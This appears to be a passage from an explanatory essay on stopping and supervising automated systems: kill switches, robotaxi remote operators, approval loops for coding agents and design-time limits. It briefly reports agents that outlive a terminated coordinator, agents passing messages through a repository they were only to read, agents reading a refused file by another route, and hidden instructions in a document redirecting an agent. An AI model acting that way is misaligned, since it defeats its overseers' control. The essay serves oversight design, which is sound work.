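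McDermid observes that such systems must keep operating until they reach a fallback state, which he calls a minimum risk state. A car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may need several days to reach port, unless it can wait for rescue where it is. He considers this the hardest kind of control to assure, because engineers must show that the system can operate safely while part of it is broken. If the broken part is the internal model, the system may choose the wrong fallback, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over with a woman underneath.

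The choice between a cooperative and a forced stop is difficult. A cooperative stop lets the system choose a suitable place and moment, but it relies on a model that may be wrong. A forced stop does not rely on the model, but it takes effect wherever the system is. Operating systems such as Linux provide both. One signal lets a program save its work before exiting, and another ends it at once. An operator can send the first, wait ten seconds and then send the second. An agent that makes 5 actions a second may take 50 more actions during that wait.

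Designers can reduce the harm of a forced stop in advance. A database can treat a group of changes as a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a migration moves records between two tables in transactions of 50, a forced stop undoes at most one unfinished group and leaves every record in one table or the other. Transactions don't correct completed changes that were wrong, so someone has to restore an earlier state. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that there may be no safe state to return to after an irreversible action. For example, restoring a database does not recall an email that the agent has already sent.

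False alarms matter more when stopping is dangerous. On Mars Polar Lander, a false touchdown signal in flight triggered an engine shutdown, which was in effect an automatic stop. A milder response makes such errors less harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to provide a range of interventions, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally terminating it. If an operator slows an email agent from five actions a second to one every ten seconds, it takes 6 actions in the next minute instead of 300, which gives the operator time to find out whether anything is wrong. However, slowing down does not help an aircraft that needs its airspeed to stay aloft.

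### Stopping a group of agents

One AI agent can launch others and give them parts of its task. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone terminates the coordinating agent but its sub-agents continue to run unsupervised. If a coordinator has launched five sub-agents and each of those has launched four more, there are 26 agents, and terminating the coordinator leaves 25 running. At 5 actions a second each, they can take 7,500 actions in the next minute.

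Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which a coordinator that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to do the same. In a chain like this one, each of the five sub-agents must pass the signal to its own four sub-agents. If one doesn't, its four keep running. A forced stop can also defeat the method if the coordinator loses power before it sends the signal. A platform can avoid this weakness by keeping its own record of which agent launched which and ending all 26 processes itself.

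In case some sub-agents keep running after a stop command, Reid and colleagues suggest giving every agent a limited lifespan, so that it shuts down even if no stop signal reaches it. They also suggest caps on the number of sub-agents, the rate of their requests and the resources they use. These caps need to be combined, because limiting the number of sub-agents is not enough if they act quickly. Ten sub-agents with ten minutes left to run can still take 30,000 actions at 5 a second each.

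These measures work best when one organisation controls all the agents. Otherwise, *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues, people may have to halt the agents at several sites simultaneously, and a separate company may run each one. These sites can include the channels between agents. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not change.

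*The Law of Stop* finds no legal instrument that provides for a halt at several sites at once. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, comes closer than most. It lists four measures: stopping inference (the computation by which a model produces its output), terminating access, suspending a particular pattern of use and shutting a system down.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

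The European Union's AI Act will require a stop function for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used in listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. A personal email assistant would probably not qualify. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must halt the system in a safe state, so cutting the power would not be enough for a system that is dangerous when it stops suddenly.

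The requirement does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to build in oversight measures such as a stop function, or to specify them for the organisations that deploy the systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly require those organisations to implement the specified measures. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that Article 14 assumes people can follow what an agent is doing in real time. The article requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but for an unrecognised failure that ability is much harder to provide than a stop button.

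### Failures that nobody listed

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that kill switches suit AI agents at all. A switch triggered by certain events works only if designers can specify those events in advance, which they often cannot do for an agent in unfamiliar situations.

Designers can partly answer this objection by specifying harmful effects instead of their causes. A limit of 20 deletions a minute could have stopped Yue's agent even if nobody had foreseen that compaction might remove an instruction. But someone still has to list the effects, and a limit on deletions would not stop an agent from sending hundreds of unwanted replies.

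The objection does not apply when a person triggers the stop. Yue had written no rule about mass deletion, yet she recognised it within minutes, and killing the processes would have worked just as well against unwanted replies. This is the best argument for having a stop button even when designers cannot predict how a system will fail. A reliable way to cut off the system's process, credentials or power covers every failure that people outside it can see in time. It probably takes less work than any other protection that covers as much, because the alternatives require designers to analyse many failures in advance or build a second system to watch the first.

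Stopping an agent is easy only if someone is already watching and the failure looks wrong to them. If Yue's agent had deleted three important messages a day from an inbox of thousands, she might not have noticed for weeks, and a trigger set at 20 deletions a minute would never have fired.

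## Remote operators and standby supervisors

Companies that run driverless cars employ people who might notice a failure that the car did not detect, but most of these people see a car only after it has requested help. The term "remote operator" covers more than one job, and the jobs differ in who has to notice that something is wrong.

| Role | What the person does | Who must notice the failure |
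|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers the system's questions, for example about a blocked lane | The system, because it decides when to ask |
| Remote driver | Steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance | The person, once connected; before that, whoever calls for the driver, usually the system |
| Standby supervisor | Watches continuously, in the vehicle or from a distance, and can step in | The person |

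### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All seven rely mainly on advisers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes staff who respond when a driverless truck sends a request but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the freeway. Motional's cars stop and propose a plan, which an agent approves or replaces.

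Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer questions from the cars, some as simple as whether a car is clean, and can suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves its question before the answer arrives. Waymo's letter to Markey says the agents "are not passively monitoring" vehicles to identify when to intervene. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but nobody has used it outside training.

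Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its automated driving system grants access, and they can then drive at up to 10 mph. They work from a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will. A Tesla with a wrong internal model might therefore fail to request help and then deny the operator access. A passenger can also call for help, but the car may be empty.

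Zoox says that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. None of the seven companies describes assigning each driverless car a person to watch it throughout a trip.

In all these designs, the car can reject advice that its software judges unsafe. This protects against an operator who is looking at old video, but it means the car evaluates the advice using its own internal model. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car that asks for help because it cannot resolve a situation has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A car whose software has misread the situation with high confidence could also reject correct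 advice, although a car that rejects a suggested path will often just stay where it is.

The companies withheld much of the information outsiders need to judge these arrangements. None disclosed how often its cars ask for help. Waymo and May Mobility declined to describe any crashes or near-misses in which remote staff had played a part, while Motional said it had had none. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, although its published totals allow a rough estimate. Tesla left several questions unanswered, citing trade secrets.

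### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to congestion.

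Few cars had trouble at first. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing that difficulties grew as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received most of its reports of stranded cars between 6 and 8 pm. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars already on the road still had to reach somewhere suitable to park.

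*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) includes Waymo's figures for that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars in the outage area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to retrieve it, though Waymo cautions that cars may not have needed remote help to move on from every stop. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

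One stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move another to let more crews in. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

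Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The software had recognised that it needed confirmation and requested it, as Waymo intended. Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

Waymo first gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. By March 2026, it had also revised how its operations team responds to outages, given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that Waymo could now notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote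 assistance". Waymo would not tell the city how many staff it had added for such surges. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has required operators to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

### How the queue builds

An example with invented numbers shows how a remote centre that copes easily on most days can become overloaded. Suppose a fleet has 1,500 cars, and each one stops to ask a question after every ten minutes of driving. Each answer takes an operator one minute, so the 50 operators on duty can give 50 answers a minute.

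If all 1,500 cars are driving, they send 150 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 100 cars a minute. More than 600 cars are standing still within ten minutes. But a stopped car sends no new requests, so the flow of requests falls as the queue grows. The fleet settles when D, the number of cars still driving, sends only as many requests as the operators can answer:

D ÷ 10 = 50, so D = 500.

The other 1,000 cars are stopped. Each minute, 50 of them get an answer, so each car waits 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 minutes, including the minute its answer takes.

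The table gives the result for other intervals between requests. It ignores the short queues that form when several requests happen to arrive together.

| Driving time between requests | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 1,485 | 15 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 1,452 | 48 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | 1,000 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 500 | 1,000 | 20 minutes |

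When each car makes a request every 100 minutes, only 15 of the 50 operators are busy at any moment. The other 35 allow the centre to cope when requests become three times as frequent, though a manager might reasonably conclude that it has too many staff. Beyond that, the number of stopped cars rises steeply. If each car made a request every ten minutes, the company would need at least 137 operators to prevent a queue, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

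In the real fleet, many cars resolved their requests without an answer, but the illustration shows why Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. If each car drives for 30 minutes between requests instead of ten, the queue disappears without new staff. However, a person then checks fewer decisions, so the fleet depends more on the cars' own judgement of dark junctions. The 7,000 crossings suggest that this judgement is usually good, but Waymo has not published how often agents corrected it.

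Every car in this queue has detected a problem. A car that misreads a junction and wrongly calculates that it has priority sends no request, so it appears in the table as driving normally. Extra operators would not help with this kind of failure, just as they would not help with errors above a confidence threshold.

### Why watching is difficult

A standby supervisor watches the system without waiting for a request for help, so they can catch failures the system cannot detect. But the supervisor of a reliable system rarely has to intervene. If a car needs rescuing once in 10,000 hours of driving, someone who watches it for 2,000 hours a year will have to step in about once every five years.

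People are poor at this kind of task. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one small step a second, and to press a key whenever it made a double step. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement. A road is more interesting than a blank dial, but Mackworth's volunteers had 12 signals every half-hour, far more than the supervisor of a good car would get.

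Someone who has stopped driving also needs time to start again. In a typical takeover study, a volunteer sits in a simulator while software drives, and researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to respond to an alert. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 25 metres per second travels 68 metres in that time. Individuals vary widely. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton gave drivers a non-urgent request to take over, the slowest took about 26 seconds, in which the same car would travel 650 metres. A remote driver would need further time to connect.

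These times start when the alert sounds, but a failure the system does not recognise produces no alert. Trent Victor and colleagues tested that situation on a track in 2018. For about half an hour, 76 people supervised a car that steered and kept its distance very reliably. The car then headed for a stationary car or a rubbish bag without reacting to it. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

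A camera that tracks a supervisor's gaze would not have caught that mistake, but it can detect a supervisor who is not watching, which was the problem in the best-known crash of a supervised test car.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its findings in 2019.

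The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. For more than four seconds, the software did not recognise this failure or warn the operator.

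The software registered that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to respond. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

The operator was looking down at her phone for most of the six seconds before the impact. She looked up about a second before it and took hold of the wheel only at the last moment. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It identified her distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

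The NTSB also held Uber responsible for how it had set up her job. A few months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and it had not done enough to counter complacency. Uber's main safeguard against errors that its software did not recognise was therefore one person who had to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happened.

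### Regulating remote operations

Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, argued after the blackout that remote staff exist for when a system "is not responsive in the way it should be". She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and ensure that companies have backup for catastrophic failures. In the same Cyprus Mail article, Koopman wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Both favour additional permits for fleets above a certain size. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced planned legislation on the location and qualifications of remote staff, communication delays and reporting.

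The companies reply that their cars do not need a person to be safe, because the software handles all real-time driving, including emergency braking, and a person adds context in unusual situations. Delays that would be dangerous in remote driving can also be acceptable when a person is only giving advice. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its US centres, and about 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Aurora adds that an intruder could not drive its trucks, because they do not accept remote steering or braking. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas.

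That record is good evidence that the driving software seldom makes errors with serious consequences, whether or not it detects them, though the comparison is Waymo's own. It does not show how much the remote staff contribute. The advisory model may be the right choice for a car this safe, given how badly people perform as full-time watchers. But an adviser does not protect against failures the software doesn't detect, and the companies should not count advisers as a safeguard against them.

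Cummings's and Koopman's proposals would mostly help with the overload seen in San Francisco. A regulator could require a drill in which requests suddenly rise tenfold before granting a larger permit. SFMTA has asked California to require emergency plans and joint exercises of this kind. KQED reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, so crowded events would be worth including in the drills.

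Disclosing how often cars request help would give only an ambiguous measure of their ability. Cummings told Wired, according to Futurism, that companies hide this figure because it would show "how not-capable these systems really are". A high figure could mean that, but it could also come from a car that requests help whenever it should, and a car that never requests help may be failing to detect when it needs it. The share of crashes and near-misses in which the car sent no request beforehand would be more useful. Companies already report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, which could require them to add whether and when the car requested help. Zoox told Markey that its reports would mention any role its remote staff had played, but staff would have played no role if they never received a request.

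## Approval loops

A car contacts a remote adviser only after its software detects a difficulty. In an approval loop, the system must get a person's consent before certain actions, even if its internal model shows nothing wrong. In principle, that person can stop a failure the system does not recognise. Coding agents are a common example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default of the company's coding agent, which asked for approval before every file change and shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). In August 2026, Anthropic replaced that default on several of its plans, partly because of how people were answering the requests.

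### From request to action

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test records. An out-of-date settings file contains the wrong server address, so the agent mistakes the live customer database for the test copy. The deletion goes through four steps, and the error can go unnoticed at each one.

1. A rule selects the actions that need consent. If the company requires consent only for live databases, and the agent's own label decides which databases are live, the rule classes this deletion as routine and nobody receives a request.
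2. The agent describes the action. Under a stricter rule that covers all deletions, it writes "Delete expired test records", which repeats its error.
3. A person accepts or refuses. The reviewer knows that the company wants the test records gone and has no other evidence about the server, so she accepts.
4. The action runs and deletes customer records. Even a sound decision can fail here if the action that runs differs from the one she read, for example because someone has since changed a script that the command starts.

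Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists "honest mistakes" among the reasons an agent may do damage. For instance, an agent may treat a shared resource as a test resource without realizing it.

Selection rules often examine the text of a command, which is a poor guide to its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. A rule that looks for the usual delete command misses a deletion carried out by a short Python program. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the operating system reads that symbol as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the whole directory. A program outside the agent also needs to enforce the selection rule, because an instruction in the conversation can be lost, as Summer Yue's was.

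A refusal also leaves the system's wrong internal model in place. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that could not read a file with their built-in tool and read it with a shell command instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "trivial monitoring" for arrangements in which a person can influence a process only by stopping it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes product designs that also let a reviewer edit an action or attach comments, so the reviewer could correct the server address as well as refuse the deletion.

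No approval loop covers an action that the agent wrongly omits, because an omission produces no request.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose the rule sends half of all harmful actions for review, 60 per cent of those show the reviewer a visible defect, and reviewers refuse 70 per cent of the ones with a visible defect. If reviewers never refuse the others, the share of harmful actions stopped is

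0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Of 1,000 harmful actions, 500 never reach a reviewer, 200 reach one but look harmless, and 90 look wrong but get accepted. Reviewers stop the other 210. The table shows what various changes would achieve.

| Change | Calculation | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 21% |
| Add a second reviewer who independently refuses 70% of visible defects | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.91 | 27% |
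| Use reviewers who refuse every visible defect | 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 | 30% |
| Make defects visible in 90% of requests for harmful actions | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 32% |
| Send 90% of harmful actions for review | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 38% |
| Send 90% for review, but with so many requests that refusals fall to 30% | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 16% |

Adding reviewers cannot raise the result above 30 per cent, because they see only the requests the rule sends them and the defects visible in those requests. Even reaching 27 per cent requires the second reviewer's mistakes to be unrelated to the first's. Two people who read the same wrong description will often make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other to check.

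Selection has the most room for improvement in this example, but the last row shows the danger of improving it just by asking more often. A better rule would send reviewers more of the harmful actions without adding many harmless ones. Better visibility is less likely to overload reviewers with requests, although they may need longer to read each one.

### Automation bias

The 70 per cent figure is an assumption, and experiments suggest that it is often too optimistic. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence.

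In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared volunteers who carried out a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Volunteers with the aid detected 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while those without it detected 97 per cent. When the aid recommended a wrong action, volunteers followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

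Expertise only partly protects reviewers against wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. The radiologists could check the image itself, which is more evidence than the reviewer of the database deletion had.

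### Approval fatigue and acceptance rates

People who answer many requests also tend to read them less carefully, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users turn the requests off and approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises with experience.

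A high acceptance rate can result from good or poor review. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 10 accepts 99 per cent. Another who accepts all 10 and refuses 10 harmless requests that she finds confusing also accepts 99 per cent, but stops no harm. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful and count how many of those each reviewer refused.

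Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous permission request in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, the basis of the new default, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but an automated reviewer may make some of the same errors as the agent.

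The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also had an interest in a result that favoured its new default. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the gap is large. The approval loop in the example would stop about 4 per cent of harmful actions if the refusal rate were 13.6 per cent instead of 70.

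Surveys suggest that many developers who review code carefully still often approve some agent actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of all respondents, 64 per cent often did so for at least one type, compared with 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

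Warning people about the risks may not help much either. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent reported approving requests without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is probably not fully explained by frequent users hearing of more incidents and receiving more requests. The answers are self-reported and do not establish causes. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code, however, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

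Fatigue also makes past approvals a bad basis for new rules. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a tool grants standing permission after ten acceptances in a row, a tired reviewer may create a rule she never meant to make.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The evidence for reducing fatigue by asking less often is mixed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

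| How permission worked | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and sent the rest to a person | 10.0 | 54% |
| Users set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

Fewer requests did not lead to better decisions. One reason may be that 18 requests in about ten minutes are too few to tire anyone. The users' rules also decided few actions in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind.

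Designers can also ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, an approach that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes as plan-level approval. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. People may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Plan approval would not have saved the customer database, however, because the plan would also have identified it as the test copy.

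### Previews from the real target

A preview can reveal that error if software generates the preview from the target of the action. Before the deletion runs, a separate program could query the server and display "Live server, 48,210 customer records, last changed 2 minutes ago". A reviewer who expected old test data would see the problem at once. If the program takes the label "live" or "test" from the same out-of-date settings file, it will repeat the agent's error.

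*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer cannot see the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from. An honest mistake by the agent could produce the same request.

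Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests accepted | Harmless requests accepted | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
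| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

A recorder supplied the evidence for the last display, without relying on the agent's account of its own actions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but after adjustment the data are also compatible with no difference. When a violation depended on several steps, people accepted 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the combined statement. In a separate test, the recorder's software detected 89.2 per cent of violations, and a reviewer would see no warning of the rest.

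Anthropic found a similar effect in its automated check, which does not receive the agent's messages or the output of its tools. When engineers included them, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The engineers think the way the agent framed the situation may have influenced the check's decisions.

Better previews take reviewers longer to read. At 100 requests a day, a reviewer would spend 27 minutes on the short descriptions in the experiment and 55 minutes on the combined statements. A company that adopts the combined statements therefore has a stronger reason to choose its requests well.

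### Planted test errors

Airport security software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, partly to measure how many the screeners miss. A company can test its approval loop the same way, by planting harmful requests that cannot run, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

By planting known errors among the requests, the company can estimate the share of harmful requests that reviewers catch, which an acceptance rate does not measure. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 20,000 requests will contain 20 harmful ones, and somebody must still identify them. Planting 20 errors can produce a rough estimate within days. If reviewers catch 14 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent.

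Planted errors may also improve reviewers' performance, because people are bad at finding what they seldom see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. This evidence comes from visual search, which is a different task from reading a command. Planted errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

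### Delaying irreversible actions

People usually approve an action before it runs, when they can only predict its effects. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user commits them. The agent can keep working, and the user reviews the files that changed instead of a list of commands.

They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task and left them in place, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as with ordinary permission requests and needed less attention from the user.

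In the six steps of an intervention, a delay lengthens T, the time before the harm. If a mail server holds each message for ten minutes, a person has ten minutes to notice a mistake that would otherwise be final. In 83 per cent of the file reports that recorded when users noticed the damage, they noticed it immediately, which suggests that even a short delay could prevent much of it. That share is probably too high for failures in general, since people seldom report damage they haven't noticed. A delay also cannot help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS asks for consent before an agent opens sensitive files.

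### Rare, slow and high-stakes decisions

Approval works best where requests are few, a wrong action would be costly and the reviewer has time to investigate. Suppose one action in 100 is harmful and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the harmful ones. If a mistake in moving a customer database takes 500 hours to repair, each review saves on average

0.01 × 0.7 × 500 = 3.5 hours.

Ten minutes of review is then well worth the time. If the action is a small edit that takes five minutes to repair, the same calculation justifies only 2.1 seconds of review, far less than the 16 seconds that people needed for even the shortest description in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Reviewing every such edit would take more time than it saved, and might make the reviewer less attentive when the database request arrived.

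A reviewer who receives two requests a week can log in to the server, count the records and ask the colleague who owns them, which gives her evidence that did not come from the agent. The organisation can also enforce the selection rule at the database server, so that every bulk deletion needs consent whatever the agent's internal model contains. Both changes raise the weak factors in the chain. If the rule catches 95 per cent of harmful actions of this type, 90 per cent of those caught show a defect and the reviewer refuses 90 per cent of those with a visible defect, the loop stops 77 per cent of the harmful actions.

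Those figures are illustrative, and most of the published experiments test quick decisions by people with little at stake. Careful review of rare requests has been studied much less. Anthropic's advice is consistent with the argument, however, because it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its automated check did far better than the paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the check let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it, a question the user could have answered directly.

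## Limits fixed before operation

If an agent's account has no permission to delete customer records, the database server rejects any command to delete them. This holds even if a reviewer approved the deletion by mistake, or never saw it because the rule that selects actions for review missed it. The limit works without anyone noticing the error while the agent is running, but someone has to decide beforehand that the agent will never need to delete those records.

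Limits set at design time differ in how much they depend on measurements taken while the system is running. A limit that depends on a measurement can fail when that measurement is wrong.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it depends on during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Removed hazard | A 30-kilogram delivery robot instead of a car | Nothing |
| Physical interlock | A switch that cuts a microwave oven's power when the door opens | Whether the door is shut |
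| Restricted operating domain | A robotaxi that may not use freeways | The car's position, and a map of the freeways |
| Minimal permissions | An account that can read a database but not change it | Which account sent the command |
| Spending cap | A prepaid card with £500 on it | The balance, which the bank keeps |
| Reversible actions | A mailbox that keeps deleted messages for 30 days | The date of each deletion |
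| Speed limit | A robot arm that moves slowly while a technician works beside it | The arm's speed, and the mode the technician has selected |

### Removing a hazard or blocking it

A 2,000-kilogram car and a 30-kilogram robot can both deliver a pizza, and both can fail to detect a child on the pavement. At 15 metres per second, the car has a kinetic energy of 225,000 joules. The robot has about 34 joules at 1.5 metres per second, so it will probably cause no more than a bruise. Software developers can also remove hazards, for instance by letting an agent practise on invented customer records. This isn't always possible, because a robotaxi has to be heavy enough to carry people, and an agent that maintains real records eventually has to work on them.

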